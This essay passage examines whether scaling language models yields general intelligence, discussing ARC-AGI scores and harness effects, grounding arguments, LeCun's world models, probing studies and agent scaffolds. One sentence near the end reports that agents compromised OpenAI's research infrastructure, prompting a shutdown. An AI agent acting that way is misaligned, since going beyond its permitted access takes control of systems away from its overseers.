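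Sutskever told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything, and that AI had moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research. Many people took this to mean that scaling was over. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified within days that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

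So Sutskever rejects full-recipe scaling. His view is fairly close to compute-led progress, except that he thinks ideas are scarcer than compute. He points out that AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working as they scaled it up, and Sutskever agreed. A good idea may therefore take much more compute to confirm than to find. Sutskever has raised $3 billion to pursue the principle he thinks is missing, but he wouldn't describe it, so outsiders can't assess it.

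### Skill, practice and the edge of the training data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet made the worry about over-practised models more precise. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems play a new game equally well, one after a million rounds and the other after ten, the second is more intelligent. Skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce it with enough training data, so a model could improve on every benchmark without becoming more intelligent.

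This is a reasonable way to compare minds, but it counts trillions of tokens of reading that a laboratory doesn't have to repeat. A battery company cares how many new powders it must make. If a language model's earlier reading cuts that number from 5,000 to 50, the inefficiency of the reading has no practical importance. Whether the reading helps with a material that nobody has made before matters a great deal.

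Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise within the space of their training examples and fail outside it. In his simplest demonstration, discussed in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), a network has to return a binary number unchanged after training only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When it receives an odd number, it still returns a 0 at the end, although a person would see the rule at once. Each output digit in that type of network has its own connections, and learning to copy the other digits doesn't help the connections for the last digit, which never had to produce a 1 in training.

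Language models mostly don't have this particular failure. A transformer can copy a token from one place in a text to another, and it uses the same parameters for every position, so it doesn't have to learn copying separately for each one. Marcus's general claim is harder to assess, because nobody can say exactly what the training data covers when a model is trained on much of the internet. A critic can suspect that a model succeeded because its training data included something similar, while a defender can attribute a failure to a lack of similar examples, a possibility that Sutskever himself raises.

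In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander looked at the track record of Marcus's examples. Marcus had published questions to which GPT-2 gave absurd answers, and GPT-3 got most of them right. Marcus and a colleague then published a list of GPT-3's mistakes, and a later version of GPT-3 corrected many of those. Alexander concluded that a model's failure on an example is poor evidence of a permanent limit. This has held up well as a forecast. But developers can read published questions too, and people kept finding new mistakes. Testing whether the underlying weakness has gone requires problems that are both new and secret.

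### Imitation and experience

Defenders of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but in a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models are the wrong starting point because they learn by imitation. They learn what a person would say next, rather than learning what happens when they act, as animals do. In Sutton's view, a system without a goal in the world has no right or wrong actions, so events can't correct it. He wants systems that learn from their own experience for as long as they operate.

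Reinforcement learning answers part of this objection, because the model learns from its own successes and mistakes. It learns slowly, since the reward usually comes only at the end of a long attempt. Sutskever told Patel that he expects developers to add a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. He thinks this would speed up learning but would not allow anything that is impossible without it.

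Sutton's argument therefore counts heavily against text-only scaling and less against the full recipe. The remaining objections are that the experience comes from exercises developers choose and ends when they freeze the parameters.

Even then, a model can learn within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. GPT-3 picked up tasks from examples in its prompt while its parameters stayed the same. If this kind of learning is strong enough, a model with fixed parameters could still make good use of trial and error.

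### ARC-AGI and its scores

Chollet designed ARC-AGI, the best-known test of quick learning, to fit his definition. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair an input and an output. For instance, the output might be the input with every closed outline filled with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the exact output for a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the organisers don't publish the tasks used for official scores. The second version has the same format but harder rules. In trials, untrained people could solve all its tasks, though no single person had to solve every one.

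The third version replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must work out what each action does, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and a model loses points if it needs more. Particle News reported at the launch in March 2026 that people solved the games reliably and that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%.

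| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early scores | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | Below 10% | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Later scores | 75.7% (OpenAI's o3 preview, December 2024) | 24% (best competition entry, November 2025) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6) and 30.2% (Claude Opus 5), both July 2026 |
| Highest by 20 November 2026 | 98.5% (several models) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

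ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list, has the latest ARC-AGI-3 scores, including 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), GPT-6.2 was the first model to reach 100%, but its users still complain of faults. This fits Sutskever's point about test scores and everyday reliability, although user complaints are weak evidence.

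Both camps can find support in the table. As Marcus and Chollet would predict, scores fell to almost nothing with each new version, even though ordinary people could solve the problems. Some models still show this drop. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scores 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2 but only 2.55% on version 3, so what it learned about grid puzzles helped it little in a game. However, it took about five years for any model to pass 75% on version 1 and a little over five months on version 3, which is the pattern Alexander described.

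### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same hidden games. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends its moves back.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

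In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each turn, the model had to work out the game again with a list of its past moves but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard set-up to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes both kinds of result.

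Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed it before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Within the Standard harness, no reasoning beat a little reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A model without hidden reasoning may do its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

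The extra 37 points came from memory, not scale, since no parameter changed. This weakens the case for text-only scaling but not for the full recipe, which includes the software around the model. Progress between models is better judged in the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which mixes scores from different harnesses. Like most recent progress, the gain in the Standard harness can't be credited to scale alone. Games of this sort are easy to imitate for practice, so some of the gain could have come from practising on similar games, as with Sutskever's over-practised student.

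ARC Prize says the adapter behind the higher score changes what the model can remember and gives it no hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* refers to researchers who attribute Astra's results to heavy prompt optimisation, which goes too far. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with a human player. The Standard harness tests how well a model can decide for itself what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions.

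Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games. The claim that people can solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person gets full marks. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Even Astra's lower score may be better than an average person's, though the comparison is loose because the hidden games are a different set.

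So the unqualified claim that models need far more trials than people is out of date for unfamiliar problems of this type. However, the games make it easy to learn from few trials. ARC Prize describes them as deterministic and closed-ended, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. In a deterministic game, one observation can establish a rule, because the same action in the same position always has the same effect. A furnace may produce a slightly different powder from one run to the next, so a chemist has to repeat an experiment before trusting the result. The chemist also can't be sure that the goal is reachable, whereas every level of the games has a solution by design.

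### Long projects with frozen parameters

A game lasts hundreds of moves, while developing a material can take years. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new long-term memories. Whether that rules out long projects depends on how much of a project can be written down.

In the Standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes that recorded where objects were, which rules it had found and which steps remained. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a research set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finder, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The human players had no such tools, so the comparison with them isn't fair, but this is much closer to how an engineer works. A working program can also be reused later,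 even if no one remembers writing it.

One model can also use notes written by another. Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37 on ARC-AGI-3 on its own and 96 with notes written by GPT-5.6. Agno ran the test itself, and the notes seem to be about the same games, which would make them something like a walkthrough. The result still shows that a frozen model can use lessons it didn't learn itself.

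Some current models can read three years of laboratory notes at once. A notebook that grows by 500 words every working day reaches about 375,000 words in that time, or roughly 500,000 tokens. Models that can't read that much at once could search it. The raw measurements and images would be far larger, so somebody has to decide what goes into the notebook.

Notes fail first when a model has to decide what to keep. Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to make that choice, in games where everything relevant was on the screen. In a laboratory, a faint discolouration may matter six months later, and a summary written on the day would probably leave it out. Compaction has the same weakness, since it also discards details before anyone knows whether they matter.

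Notes also hold only what someone can put into words. An experienced technician can tell from the look of a slurry that it needs more mixing, but may be unable to say how. A model that reads the technician's notes has a record of what happened but none of the practice, like a new employee with an excellent handover file. Sutskever makes this kind of learning central to his picture of superintelligence, which he describes to Patel as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each profession by trial and error on the job.

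Developers can train a model further on a project's records, and they already release new versions every few months. But changing the parameters takes more examples than any other part of machine learning, and a laboratory that makes three cathodes in a round has very few. Today's models can learn quickly from text in a context window, but they lose what they learned when the text is gone. Learning through training lasts but is slow. People seem to learn quickly and retain what they learn. For a project whose results are mostly numbers and short descriptions, good records may make up for much of the difference. They will help less where the work depends on manual skill or visual judgment.

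## What a model can learn about the physical world from text and video

A technician can see when a slurry needs more mixing, but how to tell never gets into the laboratory notebook. Several critics of language models think the same problem applies to physical knowledge in general. Because the models learned about the world from other people's descriptions, they argue, a larger model trained on more descriptions would still misjudge forces, materials and machines. But the critics point to different shortcomings, each with a different remedy.

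### Training, input and body

A model may be trained only on text, accept only text as input, or have no body, meaning no sensors or actuators of its own. GPT-3 had all three limitations, which is probably why people often treat them as one.

Each can also occur without the others. In one version of PaLM-E, a robot-planning system that Google described in 2023, Google left the language model's parameters as they were after training on text and trained only a separate network that converted camera images into a form the model could use. The language model could then use images and direct a robot (a simulated one in some tests), although it had itself been trained only on text. In the same year, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, but the available version accepted only text, so it could receive the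 instruments' results only as words and numbers. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that was trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes and accepts all of them as input, but has no body.

Most leading models now accept images and are trained on them, so objections to text-only training apply mainly to older models and to the text-only version of the scaling view. Text-only input is also less limiting than it sounds, because a model can receive a thermometer reading or a spectrum as numbers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the visual extensions of language models "hacks" because developers didn't train them on video and they had no grasp of everyday physics.

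### Whether words alone can carry meaning

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If someone tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, each definition would lead only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad proposed that people connect some basic words to what they can see and touch, and build the rest from those. For example, someone who knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

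Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics, but has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

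The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The meaning of words is a relation between the words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve.
2. Text contains only the words.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a model that learns only from text can't learn what the words mean.

The first premise is debatable, since much of what "Tuesday" means is its place among other words. The third is more doubtful, because people who live in the world write the text, so its patterns follow the world's patterns. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) could read the approximate latitudes and longitudes of thousands of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, which had learned only from text. The model had no map to copy, but writers mention neighbouring towns together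 and describe journeys, borders and weather, and only so many maps would fit all of these descriptions.

Some facts cannot be learned from text alone. A reader who had never seen a picture or an object could learn everything about left and right except which is which. The writer Martin Gardner called this the Ozma problem, after an early search for radio signals from other civilisations. The only known way to convey the difference in words is to describe an experiment on radioactive decay for the recipient to carry out, though a labelled photograph would also work. Such cases are rare, and few would matter in work such as battery chemistry.

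GPT-2 gave useless answers when Bender and Koller put the bear question to it, but current chatbots give sensible advice. A defender of the octopus argument can reply that the internet is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people to listen to. That seems fair, but it turns a claim about what is possible in principle into a question of how much of the world the text covers. Bender and Koller also limited their claim to systems that learn from words alone, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that has learned from captioned photographs.

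The argument that intelligence needs a body is older than language models. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people rely on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines that reacted directly to their sensors, on the principle that the world is its own best model. Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution having worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract reasoning only briefly, so the skills that feel effortless are the hard ones to build. In *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl build on this tradition and propose embodied systems as the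 next step towards AGI. Dreyfus's objection applies more to programs with hand-written rules than to neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Moravec's paradox has held up better, but it is about which skills are hard to engineer and doesn't show that a system needs a body to reason about physical things.

### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun has a numerical argument that text is not enough. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reported the current version in November 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At 3 bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes (TB). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

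16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB = 115 TB

A small child has already taken in more data through the eyes than the largest models have from text, and LeCun concludes from this that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The estimated gap used to be much wider. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed that a model trained on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 TB. He assumed that a child had 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each, for a total of about 1,150 TB. By those figures the child received nearly 60 times as much data as the model, compared with less than twice as much by today's. Most of the change comes from a tenfold cut in the estimate for the optic nerve. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post, had already found the lower figure when checking the original claim, and added that the actual information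 was probably orders of magnitude lower still.

The remaining gap depends on how one counts bytes. Three bytes are enough to store a token's number in the model's vocabulary, but a token written out as letters takes about 4.5. Counted that way, the text comes to between 90 and 135 TB, which roughly closes the gap.

More importantly, bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing, while the sentence "unsupported objects fall" states a general physical fact in 24 bytes. Fridman raised this objection in 2024, saying language is already highly compressed. LeCun answered that language is only an approximate account of what people perceive, and that people plan physical tasks by imagining the results of their actions, mostly without words. This is a better argument than the byte count because it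 concerns which information text leaves out rather than how much text there is.

Another objection to the arithmetic is that people born blind receive none of the 115 TB through their eyes and grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so general intelligence can't depend on the visual stream. They also learn a surprising amount about sight. *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars were, and gave similar reasons. The blind participants must have learned much of this from conversation. They could also touch, hear and move about, so their case doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

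A study of word ratings gives some idea of what text leaves out. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings covered emotional and other non-physical qualities, such as how pleasant a thing is, and how much people experience it through each sense or by moving each part of the body. Models agreed with people most on the non-physical qualities, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual ratings. The models are now old, and rating a word is very different from handling the thing it names. Still, the pattern is consistent with text conveying most about what people usually talk about and least about what their muscles do, and with images filling part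 of the gap.

### Predicting the gist of a scene

LeCun doesn't think feeding video to a language model would solve the problem. He wants a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system with a good world model could try out plans internally before acting. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated, so he doesn't insist on a physical body.

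Next-token prediction works because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a model might predict more wall and perhaps a painting, but it can't predict the painting's details or the texture of the carpet. A model that has to predict each pixel tends to average the possibilities, which produces a blur.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns the part of a video that the model has seen, x, into a list of numbers that summarises it, E(x). The encoder also summarises the missing or later part, y. A second network, the predictor P, tries to work out the second summary from the first and, where there is one, from an action a. Training reduces the error

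‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Because the error is measured between summaries rather than pixels, the encoder can leave the carpet out of its summaries. It could also give every scene the same summary, which would reduce the error to zero but make the model useless. JEPA systems therefore need another rule to keep the summaries different from one another. To plan, the system runs possible actions through the predictor and picks those whose predicted result is closest to a summary of the goal.

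LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, compares this with the way scientists work. The ideal gas law predicts pressure from temperature and volume, and ignores the positions of individual molecules. LeCun is surely right that useful prediction requires leaving things out, but a model may not need to be trained on summaries to learn them, since Llama 2 learned something like a map while predicting tokens.

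The fullest public test so far is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former group at Meta released in 2025. Almost all its learning came from more than a million hours of internet video, followed by less than 62 hours of robot recordings. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a robot using it could move objects it had never seen before. A later model from December 2025, VL-JEPA, combines vision and language. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that its 1.6 billion parameters roughly match the best 2-billion-parameter rivals at understanding images, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a gain in efficiency rather than a new ability.

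LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 before it had a product or a research result of its own. In September, one of its vice-presidents said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The most informative work from LeCun's circle since then is a proof by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, described in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026). It shows that LeJEPA, a version of LeCun's world model, recovers the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed. The proof assumes that the variables follow a bell curve and that the data cover the possibilities evenly.

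They tested this on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training images covered all the joint angles evenly, the model's summaries matched the true angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never passed 0.5. A second paper from the group found that current models are brittle. The theory therefore shows that such a system can learn the real structure of a scene by watching, but under conditions that would seldom hold in a working laboratory, where everyone is pursuing goals.

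Other developers of world models doubt that JEPA is necessary. Jiang (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, reports that DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of thousands of actions, from recordings of people playing. It learns by reconstructing pixels but predicts in an abstract space inside the network. Balestriero himself told Jiang's source that the biggest unknown for JEPA is how to tell whether it keeps the useful information. World Labs, whose Atlas also generates images, reports steady gains from more training compute. But it has criticised earlier generative systems, including its own, for showing "what a viewer would see, not what is", according to Transformer. No result yet settles which approach is better, and AMI Labs has not yet produced evidence against scaling.

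### Othello, taxis and orbits

Language models may develop world models without being explicitly trained to. Researchers have tested this with small language models in miniature worlds whose true state the researchers know.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of moves. It never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top choice was an illegal move about once in 10,000 turns. A second network could read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. The team then altered the activity as if a disc had changed colour, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which showed that the model was using this information about the board to predict moves.

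In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real New York taxi rides. The models gave valid routes nearly every time, but when the researchers forced detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell to about two thirds. A street map reconstructed from a model's answers contained roads that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. Models trained on random walks through the city formed a more accurate map.

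This agrees with the robot-arm result. Taxi drivers who know the way rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, and an arm pursuing a goal keeps to a few positions. The Othello games also consisted of random legal moves rather than expert play, which probably helped. Most human writing is closer to the taxi routes. Scientific papers in particular describe the procedure that worked and leave out most of the ones that failed.

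*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether accurate prediction leads a model to the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's law of gravity. Its predictions were wrong, and the formula that best fit them was nonsense and changed with each sample of solar systems. Leading language models of the time also failed to predict the forces from a few examples in their prompts, although their training data certainly included Newton's law.

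The failure is understandable because a model can continue an ellipse from the shape of the path so far, without any information about forces. Kepler could likewise predict orbits decades before Newton explained them, and nothing in the training rewarded going from prediction to explanation. But Newton explained the orbits without being able to move a planet, so a lack of intervention can't be the whole reason for the failure. The models were also small and trained on one subject, whereas a current model could write a program that applies Newton's law correctly. The taxi and orbit results are best read as a warning that a model can predict familiar cases very well with the wrong underlying structure, and that finding the error requires testing it on unfamiliar cases, such as taxi routes with detours.

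### Einstein's lift

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models also cannot invent new theories. He distinguishes three kinds of inference: induction finds a rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. He says models can do induction and, increasingly, deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction needed to reach new axioms.

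Zahavy's example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity had only one known failure, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed that on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to learn from. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor comes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy believes this step depended on simulating a bodily experience. He recommends giving AI systems interactive world models, because a system that only watches a video of a lift cannot cut the cable to see what happens.

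The history supports Zahavy's claim that errors in the data did not drive the discovery, but it gives less support to the claim about bodies. Newton's theory already predicts everything the physicist in the lift would see, but it treats the equal rates of fall as a coincidence between two kinds of mass, one that resists acceleration and one that gravity pulls on. Einstein's new idea was that this was no coincidence. A simulator built on Newton's laws would have shown him the falling objects without suggesting that idea, and the experimental results showing that the two masses match to about one part in a billion were already in print.

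*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) reports that Farmer, replying to Zahavy, accepts that much scientific abduction may need a body but makes an exception for recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. The equivalence of gravity and acceleration looks like an example. The paper also notes that if embodiment is the missing ingredient, then what the system lacks is a modality, a kind of input or output, which developers could add. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) summarises a reply by Gangloff, who doubts that the jump is a single ability and wants separate tests for its different mechanisms.

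Zahavy's claim is difficult to test because every current model was trained on text about relativity. A model that proposed the equivalence principle today might only be repeating what was in that text. It would be fairer to test a model trained only on text from before 1907, the year Einstein had the idea, although much less text survives from that time and a failure might only reflect the shortage. Until someone runs a test like this, "structurally incapable" is too strong. Zahavy limits his remedy to the physical sciences, and he asks for a simulation that the model can act in, which doesn't require a robot.

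### What only intervening can teach

LeCun illustrates the value of action with infants of about eight months, who drop one toy after another from a high chair and watch each one fall. But he also points out that astronomers predict the planets' motions very well without being able to influence them. So watching is sometimes enough, but it is hard to say when.

Suppose a cathode factory has ten years of records. Batches fired in the furnace for 10 hours pass inspection 90% of the time, and batches fired for 15 hours pass 60% of the time. Long firing may damage the powder, or the technicians may fire damp powder for longer and the dampness may spoil it. If they always fire dry powder for 10 hours and damp powder for 15, the records fit both explanations equally well.

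A model trained on these records can predict which batches will pass, and it will stay accurate as long as the technicians keep to their habits. But it can't predict what would happen if damp powder were fired for only 10 hours. The pass rate might rise to 90%, stay at 60%, or drop further. The manager could find out by firing a few dozen damp batches for 10 hours, but not from another ten years of records or from video of the furnace.

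An observer could have told the two causes apart if the technicians had sometimes forgotten to check for damp and somebody had recorded the damp. Astronomers have an easier task because few forces significantly affect a planet's motion, and none of them depends on anyone's habits.

Text has an advantage over video here because scientific papers report what people deliberately changed and what happened next. If another factory has published the trial with damp powder, a language model can answer the manager's question without any experience of furnaces. Dreamer 4 similarly learned what actions do in Minecraft from recordings that included the players' key presses. Both models rely on actions that other people took. If nobody has tried the shorter firing time on damp powder, and the result can't be predicted from chemical theory, the model needs a person or a machine to run the trial.

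## How a model that only produces outputs becomes part of a system that acts

A language model can't run the damp-powder trial itself, but whether its output is only a suggestion depends on what the output is connected to. The input-output argument starts from the reasonable premise that a model is only a function (P1), but it doesn't follow that models in general can suggest physical steps but can't carry them out (P3).

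### The loop

Suppose that ordinary software runs a model again and again and keeps a record of everything that has happened so far. Each round has three steps:

1. aₜ = f(hₜ)
2. oₜ = the result of carrying out aₜ
3. hₜ₊₁ = hₜ followed by aₜ and oₜ

Here f is the model, hₜ is the record at step t, and aₜ is the model's output. The record begins with the goal. Something outside the model carries out the output and returns an observation, oₜ, such as an error message or a thermometer reading. The software adds the output and the observation to the record, and the model runs again on the longer version.

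The function f stays the same, but its outputs change because its input changes. If the record shows that the furnace reached only 700°C when the last output specified 750°C, the next output can allow for the difference.

A thermostat is about the simplest example. It is a function with one input, the temperature, and two possible outputs, on and off. It heats a house because a wire connects it to the boiler. If somebody cuts the wire, the function has no effect on the house.

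People fit the description too. For a surgeon, hₜ is the brain she was born with and everything that has reached it so far, and f turns hₜ into the next signals to her muscles. Her brain changes as she learns, but hₜ includes the surgeries that changed it, so the same fixed f describes her as both a beginner and an expert. If her behaviour is partly random, f can return probabilities, as a language model does. Her brain can't hold a scalpel itself, but it sends signals that her hands carry out.

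So P3 is true of a model with nothing attached to it, as it is of a brain with nothing attached to it, but it is false if it means that no system built around such a model can act. This result is limited. A thermostat and a surgeon both fit the formula, so fitting it doesn't show what a system can do, or that training will find a function good enough for a particular job. A real model also sees only as much of the record as fits in its context window, which brings back the problem of continual learning.

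The loop also increases what a function can compute. A single run of a language model does a bounded amount of calculation, but the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it. Alan Turing's imaginary computer of 1936 had a small, fixed table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. The table was a very simple input-output function, but with enough tape the machine could carry out any computation. A commenter on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from 2023, cites a similar theoretical result that even a very simple next-token predictor can in principle learn to compute anything a computer can, if its training data spell out the intermediate steps in enough detail. The result does not show that such data can be found for open-ended research.

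### A software task, turn by turn

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that carries out the model's outputs and keeps the record. Suppose a battery laboratory asks an agent for a function that averages the capacity readings in a file, and supplies six tests that the function must pass. The work might go like this:

| Turn | What the model outputs | What the scaffold does | What joins the record |
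|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to see the file | Opens the file | The first lines of readings |
| 2 | Code for the function and a request to run the tests | Saves the code and runs the tests | Four tests pass; one error says that "n/a" is not a number |
| 3 | New code that skips entries that aren't numbers | Saves the code and runs the tests | Five tests pass; an empty file causes a division by zero |
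| 4 | New code that returns "no data" for an empty file | Saves the code and runs the tests | All six tests pass |
| 5 | A short summary with no further request | Ends the loop and displays the summary | Nothing |

The model makes every decision about the code, including what each error means and when the work is finished. The scaffold contains nothing about averages or batteries, so it would work just as well for building a web page. Its core can be a few dozen lines long.

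A person can also do the scaffold's job. In 2023 many programmers copied code out of ChatGPT, ran it, and pasted the error message back in. When software took over these steps, the model didn't have to change, but the two together could now write and repair a program without anyone's help.

Agents built on models that only produce outputs can affect much more than a test file. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration*, its September 2026 report on how its researchers use agents, that in July it temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

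### Who built the scaffold?

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that engineers wrote the scaffold. No language model has acquired one from a larger training run alone. On this view, scaling produced a better function, which people then turned into an agent.

The objection succeeds against text-only scaling, because that view doesn't include a scaffold. Adding a loop was also not enough for the early agents. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists used a program called AutoGPT to run GPT-4 in a loop, and it often repeated the same steps or lost track of the goal. Later models became much better at this kind of work, partly because developers trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks that involved tools.

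Full-recipe scaling includes tools and reinforcement learning from the start, so it is no objection that engineers supplied them. Some evidence also suggests that the models account for most of the improvement. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. METR ran most of the models in the same scaffold, and the newer ones still completed far longer tasks. But the recipe needs practice tasks with reliable checks, and people still do much of the work of providing them.

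The objection hardly affects compute-led progress, which expects engineers to keep adding things.

A sceptic may object that the defenders have won by definition. This is partly fair, because full-recipe scaling becomes very hard to refute if "tools" can include a chemistry laboratory with robots. A more useful question is how much has to be added and how difficult that is. Software needs only a small program that anybody can write, while making cathodes would need furnaces, powder handling and measuring instruments, which more training compute doesn't provide.

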